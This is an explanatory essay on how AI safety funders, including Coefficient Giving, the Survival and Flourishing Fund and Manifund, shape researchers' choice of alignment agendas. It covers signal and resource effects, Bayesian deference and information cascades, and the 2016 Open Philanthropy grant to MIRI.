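# How funders' grant decisions influence which AI alignment agendas researchers pursue

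## Who funds alignment research, and what a grant makes public

Alignment research studies how to design AI systems that follow their users' intentions and behave in desirable ways. An agenda is a line of alignment research with its own problem and methods, and a theory of why solving the problem would help. For example, interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network is computing, while agent foundations researchers look for mathematical descriptions of goal-directed systems in general.

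Outside the AI companies, most alignment research depends on grants, and a few philanthropic funders supply most of the money. When a funder backs one agenda and passes over another, it changes what researchers can afford to do. It also gives other researchers and funders evidence of what a well-informed organisation thinks of each agenda, and some of them will act on that evidence without ever receiving the funder's money.

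### Resource effect, signal effect and steering

Suppose a foundation announces in January that it wants to fund research on detecting deception in language models. A doctoral student who had planned a thesis on agent foundations reads the announcement and switches to deception detection. In June the foundation gives a four-person laboratory $2 million over two years, and the laboratory hires three researchers and rents computing time. In July the foundation publishes the grant amount on its website with a paragraph explaining its reasons. A second foundation, which has no technical staff, reads the paragraph and offers the laboratory another $500,000.

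The new salaries and computing time are the resource effect, which is what a grant changes by paying for things. The second foundation's offer is a signal effect, because it came about when others learned of the first foundation's grant, its size and the reasons for it. The student switched because of steering, which is a funder's announcement of the topics it wants to fund. The switch happened five months before anybody received money, and it would have happened even if the foundation had then rejected every applicant.

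The first two effects are easier to separate if we imagine the same grant made in secret. The laboratory would still hire its three researchers, but the second foundation would never make its offer. The effects are much harder to separate in real data, because the second foundation's $500,000 also pays for salaries. A count of the laboratory's staff two years later would include both people hired with the first grant and people hired with the money its publication attracted. The student might have switched anyway, because interest in deception was growing, and that interest may be why the foundation wrote its notice.

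### The funders in 2026

Funders usually budget for AI safety rather than for alignment research alone. AI safety also includes policy work, computer security and the training of newcomers, and nearly all the figures below cover this wider field.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of alignment research. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and Asana. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking put its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

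The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Part-time evaluators, twelve in 2026, recommend grants on tracks with different themes. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder that year and supplied $29 million of a $63 million round. A newer platform, Lightcone Commons, pools money from several donors and uses a similar procedure.

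The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, and closed in August 2026. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds describes as early-stage, fast and tolerant of failure. *Closing the LTFF*, by the outgoing manager, says the successor took a new name because the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team using that name would have started with a reputation it had not earned. On that view, people who took a grant from the old fund as a mark of quality were trusting a few evaluators, and the fund's name was a useful signal only while those evaluators stayed.

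Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give and runs its own private funds. Manifund is a website where applicants post proposals publicly. It also gives individuals budgets to make grants on their own judgement, a practice called regranting. It has done this every year since 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, mainly pays academics, through calls for proposals.

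The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, has three priority programmes, one of which it calls AI resilience. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for that programme. By November it had not published a list of recipients or a way to apply. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million to which Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and others contribute. Nobody has published how much each contributed.

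The 1 November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares most of these organisations. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation (British and Swedish pooled fund) | no figure | $100M |
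| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (multi-donor fund for urgent gaps) | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact (training organisation, new to large-scale grantmaking) | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Berlin, launched September 2026) | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M |
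| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M |

### Why published totals differ

Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is $351 million, while the table has $409 million. MATS, a research training programme, reports that Coefficient's technical AI safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants that year. That figure is from *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page advertising places with Coefficient's grantmakers.

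Much of the gap arises because the figures cover different things. Manifund added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, $324.3 million from the transformative AI fund and $85 million from the global catastrophic risks fund. Coefficient counted technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and the MATS page describes one team. None of the three figures is for alignment research alone, though the smallest probably comes closest. The $35 million in the table for the Survival and Flourishing Fund also includes money for causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the fund's 89 recipients by subject and put 86% of the money under AI, so about $5 million went to other causes.

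Some grants never appear on a public list. Manifund found several large grants missing from Coefficient's database, including Coefficient's 2026 grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation. Manifund also notes in its bulletin that Coefficient's $351 million is more than the total on the transformative AI fund's list for 2025. Unlisted grants would explain the difference, but so would grants that Coefficient files under its other fund, and the public lists don't show which explanation is right.

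The amount a funder commits in a year can also differ from the amount it pays out. A funder that reports commitments counts a five-year grant in full in the year it signs. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of the field's funding last updated in January 2025, gives the example of an $11 million, five-year grant that Open Philanthropy made in 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Funding therefore looks high in 2021 and low in the next four years, although the centre may have spent the money evenly. The difference is larger at the OpenAI Foundation, which by September 2026 had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million, according to a report in *Inside Philanthropy* that Manifund cites.

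Recipients also announce their funding, and these announcements overlap with the funders' totals. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports the commitments that FAR.AI, a research organisation, received during 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Adding that sum to the funders' figures counts the same money twice. Public databases are also uncertain, since Manifund's *Trace*, the broadest of them, uses guesses where funders report nothing.

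### How much comes from one funder

Coefficient provided roughly 70% of the funding in the 2025 column. The column adds up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient's $409 million is 72%. Replacing that figure with Coefficient's own $351 million lowers the share to 69%.

For 2026, the column adds up to about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's share falls to 54%. This share is much less certain than the 2025 one because it rests on forecasts. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate, and Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring material that Longview has since taken down. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share would be 62%.

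The rows are not independent either. In 2025 Coefficient granted BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and in 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money. Moskovitz now also pays into the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. For the resource effect, this makes the field more concentrated than the percentages suggest, because several funders would shrink if Moskovitz's fortune did. The signal effect depends on who made the judgement. When Moskovitz pays for a project that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators chose, onlookers learn something about those evaluators' opinion but little about Coefficient's.

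Funding also looks less concentrated when measured by the number of grants instead of dollars. Coefficient lists 232 grants for 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 88, Schmidt Sciences 27 and the Long-Term Future Fund 20, and Manifund's donors paid for 144 projects. Coefficient made about 45% of these countable grants, but its true share is probably lower because Longview, Macroscopic and the Tactical Opportunities Fund publish no yearly numbers. Its average grant was about $1.8 million, compared with about $41,000 for the average project on Manifund.

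These shares cover only grants, but a good deal of alignment research is funded in other ways. AI companies pay their own alignment researchers out of revenue or investment, and no grant database includes that spending. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated this spending for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. The estimate assumed that Anthropic had 164 employees, so it is far too old to compare with the 2026 column. Because a company's researchers do not need Coefficient's approval to start work on an agenda, a share calculated from grants overstates Coefficient's influence on the field as a whole.

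The table also omits most government money, including the UK's Alignment Project and AI Forge, an American programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation that offers universities about $1.5 million per award. The chipmaker Nvidia is not in the table either. In October 2026 it promised computing worth $250 million over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents.

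### What an outsider can see of a decision

An outsider can normally learn who received a grant, how much, roughly when and for what broad purpose. Some funders also publish the length of the grant, and some give their reasons for making it. Funders often publish this information late. For example, seven grants dated the first quarter of 2026 did not appear in the Long-Term Future Fund's public list until the second half of October, so a researcher who relied on the list to see what the fund favoured was at least six months behind.

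Funders normally don't publish rejections or the amounts applicants requested. As a result, a $300,000 grant looks the same on a funder's website whether the group asked for $300,000 or $2 million, though the decision was much less favorable to the group that asked for $2 million.

Disagreement inside the funder is just as hard to see from outside. Coefficient Giving says that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Outsiders may read such a grant as the considered view of the field's largest funder when it is the view of two of its staff, and the public record doesn't show whether colleagues would have decided otherwise.

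A few funders disclose more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the sum from every evaluation track for each recommendation. For the technical research of the Agent Foundations Field Network, the main track recommended $43,000, the Freedom track $97,000 and the Fairness track nothing; a further $25,000 labeled "Mean" brought the total to $165,000. A zero could mean that evaluators thought poorly of the work or that it fell outside their theme. The fund also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists what the evaluators would have supported with more money, in the hope that other donors will step in.

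On Manifund, individual donors often post a public comment with their donations. One regrantor gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong and Lightcone Commons, and wrote that it "tends to have a harder time getting funding from the usual suspects". Other funders' reluctance was public enough to be noticed by the regrantor, who treated it as a reason to give.

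Longview, by contrast, sends reports on its private funds straight to the donors, which allows those funds to support riskier or confidential projects, as *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains. A grant that only donors hear about provides the same resources as a public one, but gives other researchers almost no signal about what funders support.

Other funders can sometimes see much more than researchers can. On Lightcone Commons, a prospective funder can read every application and almost every evaluation, including those for rejected projects, before committing any money. A funder who has read the arguments against a project can therefore draw different conclusions from a grant decision than a researcher who has seen only a name and an amount.

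The absence of a grant is the hardest thing for a researcher to interpret from a public list. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, so it may never have considered a group that is missing from its list. The group may also have received a private grant, or Coefficient may have liked its proposal but rejected it, since Coefficient says it expects to turn down many good ones. When grantmaking.ai, a small programme hosted by Manifund, gave away $1 million in July 2026, it published figures that funders usually keep private: 581 applications, 91 endorsements from reviewers and 33 grants. At least 58 projects had a reviewer's endorsement but got no money.

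## When a funder's decision outweighs a researcher's own judgement

A researcher who finds a grant on a public list has to decide how much weight to give it against their own view of the work. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief from new evidence, gives an exact answer if we know how often the funder and the researcher are right. Nobody knows those rates for a real funder, so the percentages in the examples below are invented, but they still show which facts matter and how much.

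### One grant against one opinion

The rule is simplest in odds. A claim with a 75% chance of being true has odds of 3 to 1, or just 3, and a claim with a 50% chance has odds of 1. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

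Suppose an agenda is as likely to be good as bad, so the odds that it is good start at 1. A researcher studies it and concludes that it is bad. The researcher's conclusions are right 60% of the time, so they would reach this one for 40% of good agendas and 60% of bad ones. The odds fall to 4/6, which is a 40% chance that the agenda is good. Then a funder that backs 70% of good agendas and 30% of bad ones announces a grant, which multiplies the odds by 7/3:

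(7/3) × (4/6) = 1.56

Odds of 1.56 are a probability of 61%, so the researcher should now think the agenda is probably good and follow the funder, although the researcher's own evidence is still against it.

That evidence still lowers the researcher's estimate, because a person with no opinion of their own would have gone to 70%. A second, independent and equally reliable piece of evidence against the agenda would lower the estimate to 51%, and a third would lower it to 41%. This funder's grant therefore slightly outweighs two of the researcher's own observations. A researcher whose judgement was right more than 70% of the time should keep their own view.

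The share of agendas that are good also matters. If only one agenda in five is good, the same grant should raise a neutral onlooker's estimate of the chance that this one is good from 20% to 37%, and the doubtful researcher's to 28%. Both should still think the agenda is probably not good.

### A second grant

Suppose a second funder, as reliable as the first, also backs the agenda. If it judged the agenda independently, its grant multiplies the odds that the agenda is good by 7/3 again, and a neutral onlooker goes from 70% to 84%. If it copied the first funder, it would have made the grant whether or not the agenda was good, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the onlooker should stay at 70%.

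Often the onlooker cannot tell whether the second funder copied the first or judged the agenda independently. Suppose the two are equally likely. Once the first grant is public, a second follows 85% of the time if the agenda is good and 65% of the time if it is bad. Seeing the second grant therefore brings the onlooker's confidence that the agenda is good to 75%. This is a little below the midpoint between 70%, the figure if the second funder certainly copied, and 84%, the figure if it certainly did not. It is below the midpoint because a copier always follows a grant, while an independent funder does so only 58% of the time, so the second grant is some evidence of copying. It raises the chance that the second funder copied from 50% to 63%.

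Two funders can also make the same mistake without either copying the other. Suppose both consult the same advisers, who judge 75% of agendas correctly, and each funder follows the advice 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time. Each funder still backs 70% of good agendas and 30% of bad ones. But their two grants together raise the onlooker's confidence that an agenda is good only to 74%, and more grants from funders with the same advisers can never raise it past 75%, because the grants only show what the advisers thought. Ten independent grants would raise it to 99.98%. Shared advice is hard to detect from a list of grants, since each funder can truthfully report that it made its own decision. Funders on Lightcone Commons, who can all read the same evaluations, may have roughly this problem.

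An onlooker who misses the overlap becomes far too confident. Counting one grant and five copies of it as six independent judgements gives more than 99% confidence, when the right figure is 70%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of theory, describes a model in which everyone assumes that earlier people decided independently. As a result, later people give the earliest opinions far too much weight and become very sure of wrong answers.

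### How a sequence of choices locks in

When a researcher joins an agenda because of a grant, others deciding what to work on can see that choice too. Two 1992 papers model what happens when people choose one after another and can see earlier choices but not the reasons for them.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out 51% confident that A is better, and each person has one further piece of evidence, all of equal quality. Ninety-nine people have evidence for B, but the one person with evidence for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers what the first knew, finds that it cancels their own evidence, falls back on the initial 51% and also goes to A. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, because the second would have gone to A with either kind of evidence. The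 third is therefore in the same position as the second, as is everyone after them, so all 100 eat at A, even though their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better. Banerjee counts academics who take up a "hot" topic among the people who choose in this way.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave the pattern its name. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later choices add no information. Their simplest model has no initial lean towards either option, and it takes one step longer to lock in. Here it is with funders whose private evidence about an agenda is right 60% of the time:

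1. The first funder has favourable evidence and makes a grant. Everyone can infer what its evidence was.
2. The second funder makes a grant if its own evidence is favourable. If its evidence is unfavourable, the two pieces cancel and it tosses a coin. Suppose it makes a grant.
3. The third funder sees two grants. Even with unfavourable evidence it should put 53% on the agenda being good, so it makes a grant whatever its evidence.
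4. The fourth funder learns nothing from the third grant and faces the same choice as the third funder did. So does every funder after it.

An onlooker should be 63% confident that the agenda is the right choice after the second grant, and no more confident after the fiftieth. Over many such sequences, funders settle on the right choice 63% of the time, which is hardly better than the 60% each would manage alone. If 100 funders published their evidence instead, following the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The outcome also depends on the order in which funders choose. If the first two have favourable evidence and the next two have unfavourable evidence, everyone can end up backing the agenda, while the reverse order can lead everyone to reject it.

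A cascade starts even sooner when everyone knows that the first person to choose is better informed than the rest. Suppose the funder from the first example, which backs 70% of good agendas and 30% of bad ones, makes a grant, and 100 researchers with 60% reliable evidence then decide in turn whether to join the agenda. The first researcher follows the grant whatever their own evidence. The second therefore learns nothing from the first's choice and follows the grant too, as do the rest. If the agenda is bad, about 60 of them had evidence against it that nobody else saw.

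In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues call such a first mover a fashion leader. They also prove that everyone from the third person onwards does better if the first is slightly worse informed than the others than if the first is slightly better informed. When the first person is slightly worse informed, the second relies on their own evidence, and later people can learn from that choice. Some courts have junior judges vote first for a similar reason, including the ancient Sanhedrin and present-day US Navy courts, which the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues mentions.

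Deference also removes the reason to investigate. The researcher in the first example would follow the grant whether their own assessment came out for or against the agenda, so spending a week on the assessment could not change what they do. The survey shows that if private evidence takes any time, effort or money to collect, only the first person in the simple model will collect it, and assessing an alignment agenda properly can take much longer than a week.

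Some evidence suggests that people behave like this outside the models, though none of it comes from research funding. The survey cites a study of transplant patients who refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. It also cites an experiment in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own information.

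### What breaks a cascade

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can end it. In the sequence of funders, the onlooker's belief stayed at 63% however many grants followed. If a laboratory then publishes a negative result that is only as reliable as one funder's private evidence, the belief drops to 53%. The next funder whose own evidence is unfavourable is then at 43% and declines, and from that point funders' choices again reveal their private evidence. Ending a cascade behind the better-informed funder takes slightly stronger evidence. A negative public result that is right 60% of the time would leave a doubtful researcher at 51%, still just willing to follow, while one that is right 65% of the time would leave that researcher at 46%.

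Bikhchandani and colleagues offer a possible real case from a village in New Mexico. The share of its 84 growers who planted a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided it tasted worse than the old corn.

A cascade breaks easily only if people understand that most of the crowd was copying. The survey describes a model by Bohren in which people underestimate how much others copy, so they treat each new follower as fresh evidence and can become increasingly certain of the wrong answer. Fifty researchers working on an agenda would then look like fifty independent endorsements, and one negative paper would change few minds.

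Cascades are also less likely when people can choose how much to commit. Banerjee points out that someone who can vary the size of an investment reveals more of their evidence than someone who can only say yes or no. A funder can give $50,000 or $5 million, so the size of a copied grant may show how confident the funder is. A doctoral student picking a thesis topic has no comparable way to show doubt. If funders do size grants by their confidence, copying among researchers should hide more evidence than copying among funders.

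Academic rewards also discourage cascades, because the first person to discover something gets most of the credit. In a version of the model with a larger prize for being first, Banerjee finds that people trust their own evidence for longer. But they can still give up the chance of the prize and join the crowd once it is big enough.

### Copying for reputation and following the money

In both of the 1992 models, people copy because they want the right answer and bear the consequences of their own choices. A grantmaker who spends a donor's money also has to look competent. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their professional reputations may mimic other managers and ignore good private information, which can be sensible for the manager but wasteful for everyone else.

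*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) explains the mechanism. An employer cannot tell able managers from poor ones. Able managers see the same informative evidence, while poor managers see only noise. Two managers who agree are therefore more likely to be able managers, even when they turn out to be wrong.

To put this into numbers, suppose two grantmakers each have an even chance of being able. Able ones share a piece of evidence that is right 80% of the time, and poor ones are in effect tossing coins. The first grantmaker backs an agenda, but the second has unfavourable evidence. If the donor assumes that both act on their own evidence, the donor will later give these chances that the second grantmaker is able:

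| Second grantmaker's choice | If the agenda turns out good | If it turns out bad |
|---|---|---|
| Backs the agenda | 65% | 46% |
| Declines | 13% | 53% |

The two pieces of evidence cancel, so the agenda is equally likely to turn out well or badly. Backing it gives the second grantmaker an average score of 56%, and declining gives 33%. Being wrong alone is by far the worst result. In the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) sums up the motive as "share the blame".

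The pressure remains even if nobody finds out whether the agenda was good. The donor can then judge the grantmakers only by whether they agreed with each other, and would put the probability that a grantmaker is able at 60% if they agreed and 33% if they did not.

Reputational copying does not require able managers to share evidence, as they do in the example. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that Scharfstein and Stein needed this assumption only because of a special restriction on managers' initial beliefs. Without that restriction, managers copy one another even when their evidence is independent. This makes the theory easier to apply to grantmakers, although extending it from company managers to alignment funders is still an inference.

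A third kind of follower may think the funder is wrong and not mind others knowing it, but follow anyway because researchers need salaries and computing time. A researcher who gives an agenda a 20% chance of being good may still join it if it is the only one hiring. This is the resource effect, and the researcher's move is no evidence about the agenda's quality. Joining a crowd can also bring shared software and colleagues who can review one's work. When the survey's model includes a reward for choosing what others choose, the second person copies the first regardless of their own evidence, and so does everyone after them.

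Suppose that ten researchers move into an agenda in the six months after a large grant. Any of the three motives would produce those moves, and so would a common cause, such as a general rise in interest in the topic. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this last case spurious herding and think it may be impossible to separate from real copying in financial data. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that copying for information and copying for reputation can lead to identical choices, although the incentives differ.

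We could tell the motives apart if we could change one circumstance at a time. Researchers who follow a grant because they think the funder knows something would still follow it if nobody could see their choice, while those who follow it to protect their reputation would go back to their own evidence. Researchers who move for the money would leave if another agenda offered the same salaries. If a common cause drew both the funder and the researchers to the agenda, the researchers would have moved even if the grant had been secret. Grant databases record none of this, so we can't tell from a count of who moved after a grant how many of them trusted the funder's judgement.

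### When deference is rational

A researcher who wants to work on the best agenda has good reason to let a grant override their own view when the funder is better informed than they are, its errors are independent of the researcher's, and it made the grant because it thought the agenda was good.

The third condition is the easiest to investigate, at least where a funder publishes its reasons. Funders also make grants because a team is talented, a gap is urgent or other donors have stayed away. Suppose the funder in the first example decides half its cases on such grounds and funds half of those, regardless of the agenda's quality. It then backs 60% of good agendas and 40% of bad ones. A grant from this funder cancels the researcher's own unfavourable evidence, leaving them with a 50% estimate that the agenda is good and no reason to follow the funder.

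Independence matters because a researcher and a funder may have learned what they know from the same people. If a researcher likes an agenda because of an influential report, and the funder made its grant because of the same report, the grant is not independent evidence. The researcher might move to 78% when the evidence supports a good deal less. A researcher can also end up too low. If the researcher had already sent their objections to the funder, and the funder gave them full weight before making the grant, the researcher should go to 70%, not 61%, because subtracting the objections again would count them twice.

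Whether the funder is better informed depends partly on what it can see. A funder may have read unpublished results and confidential references, and it can compare hundreds of proposals, but a specialist may still understand the central technical problem better than anyone on the funder's staff. The usual way to settle such a question is to look at a track record, but this takes a lot of data. An observer would need to know how roughly 80 decisions turned out before the gap between a funder that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time exceeded two standard errors. Some of those decisions should be rejections, which funders rarely publish.

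Coefficient Giving makes more than enough grants in a year for such a count, but alignment research has no equivalent of a clinical trial. Many agendas aim to make future systems safe, and nobody can observe whether they succeed until those systems exist. Some agendas produce quicker results. For example, researchers can hide a flaw in a network and check whether an interpretability method finds it. But a method that passes this test may still fail on a more capable system that conceals its flaws.

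Onlookers tend to judge a funder's choice by the agenda's papers, citations and number of researchers. These are poor checks on the funder's judgement, because a grant and the researchers it attracts increase all three. If ten researchers join an agenda after a grant, they will probably publish more papers on it the next year whether the agenda is good or bad. Someone who takes those papers as proof that the funder chose well will defer more readily to its next grant, without having learned anything about how often the funder is right.

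## Grant size as a statement: the MIRI grants of 2016 to 2020

Funders rarely explain how they chose the size of a grant, so outsiders can seldom check whether they have interpreted it correctly. Open Philanthropy did explain its choice in 2016, when it made the first of four general grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It published the range of amounts it had considered, its doubts about the research and its reasons for funding MIRI anyway. MIRI published a reply, and donors argued in public about what the decision meant.

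MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It spent its early years explaining the dangers of advanced AI and turned to full-time mathematical research in 2013. Its main agenda, agent foundations, rests on the idea that theory developed today will make it easier to align AI systems later, as the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues. One problem on this agenda is logical uncertainty, or how confident to be in a mathematical statement that nobody has had time to prove. For example, someone who has not calculated a distant digit of pi should think it as likely to be a 5 as a 3. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. It requires each possible value to have a probability of 0 or 1, because logic already determines the digit.

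### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers, along with one or two outsiders from a group of seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisers then met for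 a day to compare impressions.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that agent foundations had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. But the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

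Most of the reviewers thought the papers were technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on getting a theorem prover to reason about its own proofs. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the whole sample to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers added that a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

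### Choosing $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 for one year because it felt that amount would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". If it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have given about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers.

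Open Philanthropy wanted the amount to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it strongly enough to meet all its funding needs. It expected to give similar sums to academic groups that were good but not among the very best. But it warned readers not to conclude that it rated MIRI's research as highly as theirs, because part of the money recognised MIRI's other contributions.

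Those contributions included early work on the alignment problem, which MIRI had written about in depth as early as 2001. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support in recognition of this work. MIRI had also helped to start other organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the considerable time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review, although Open Philanthropy said this would not have justified the full amount.

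Other reasons for the grant concerned what MIRI might do next. It had recently started a second agenda closer to machine learning, which Open Philanthropy had not reviewed in depth. MIRI was also unusually pessimistic about standard approaches to safety, and Open Philanthropy thought the field would benefit from some researchers looking for ways those approaches could fail. Finally, Open Philanthropy might have misjudged agent foundations, since few people were qualified to assess it and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about it longest, tended to be the most optimistic. If the agenda proved valuable, a grant would matter a great deal because conventional funders were unlikely to pay for it.

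Almost none of this amounted to approval of agent foundations, so a researcher who joined the agenda because a well-informed funder had just given its main organisation $500,000 would have misunderstood the grant.

The amount was an imprecise measure even of the funder's attitude, because the same internal disagreement could have produced quite a different figure. In December 2016 Open Philanthropy published its staff's suggestions for individual donors, in which Dewey described the size of the grant as "fairly arbitrary". He recommended MIRI as a reasonably strong option but advised donors not to treat the funder's decision as decisive evidence. Nick Beckstead, who had led the investigation, reported that Christiano and Carl Shulman, two people whose judgement he trusted, thought the grant should have been larger. He added that both had some connections to MIRI, and that other people he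 trusted were unenthusiastic but less likely to say so publicly.

### MIRI's reply

MIRI told its supporters that the grant "isn't a full endorsement" and that the reviews were generally negative, but it disagreed about what the reviews proved. Before the outside reviews began, Beckstead had asked MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, to predict the results. Soares (2016) published his answers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. He had put the chance that an outside reviewer would call a paper "good" at 25%, 20%, 10%, and 8% for the four papers. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much longer conversations.

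If that is right, the negative reviews are weak evidence. Suppose, using invented rates, that reviewers are unimpressed 90% of the time when a group has made no real progress and 80% of the time when it has. One unimpressed review would lower a reader's confidence that the group has made progress from 50% to 47%. Seven independent ones would lower it to 30%, so even a small difference in rates can matter with enough reviews. One favourable review would raise it from 50% to 67%, because favourable reviews are twice as common when there has been progress.

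Soares's comments also explain why good work might look unimpressive. They include an email from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, who expected useful safety techniques to have very simple cores. He expected reviewers who had not struggled with the problem for years to think they could have come up with such ideas themselves. Soares agreed that two of the papers on logical uncertainty were not compelling alone. One described how to respect logical relations between statements, and the other how to learn from patterns among them. He thought the interesting discovery was that the simplest methods for each were incompatible, and trying to combine them had led to logical induction.

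He traced most of the disagreement about priorities to two questions that reviewers could not settle by reading proofs. On the first, he thought it would be very hard to align a system more intelligent than humans without a principled understanding of how it reasons. On the second, he thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of advanced AI people built first. Someone who rejected both views could reasonably find the same theorems much less important.

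Gregory Lewis, who had criticised MIRI's lack of tangible results for years, was unconvinced. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and had spent 100 hours on the agenda. Lewis argued that if MIRI could not persuade Dewey, the most likely explanation was that the research was poor or misdirected, not that it was difficult to explain. Soares partly blamed himself. He said a summary Dewey wrote midway through the review had revealed many misunderstandings, and that he should have checked for them sooner.

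In 2017 Dewey tested MIRI's argument against the content of the reviews, a more useful check than the scores. If the reviewers had misunderstood the papers, he would have expected inaccurate and dismissive reviews. Instead, most of them described the papers' questions and conclusions thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately. This makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation for the low opinions, though a reviewer who understands a paper can still be wrong about whether its agenda will eventually matter.

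### How donors read the grant

The amount was ambiguous even to people who had read the explanation. The *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, a donor's comparison of AI risk organisations, observed that $500,000 was less than Open Philanthropy could have given but more than "the default, zero". The decision would look favourable to a reader who had expected nothing but unfavourable to one who had expected $1.5 million.

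The comparison also criticised the review. Open Philanthropy had disclosed close personal ties between its staff and MIRI's, including shared housing, and had not compared MIRI with other places to give. The focus on newer staff could mislead, because an organisation can hire productive people while its older researchers produce less. The author judged the papers independently and called logical induction very impressive before Open Philanthropy had said anything similar.

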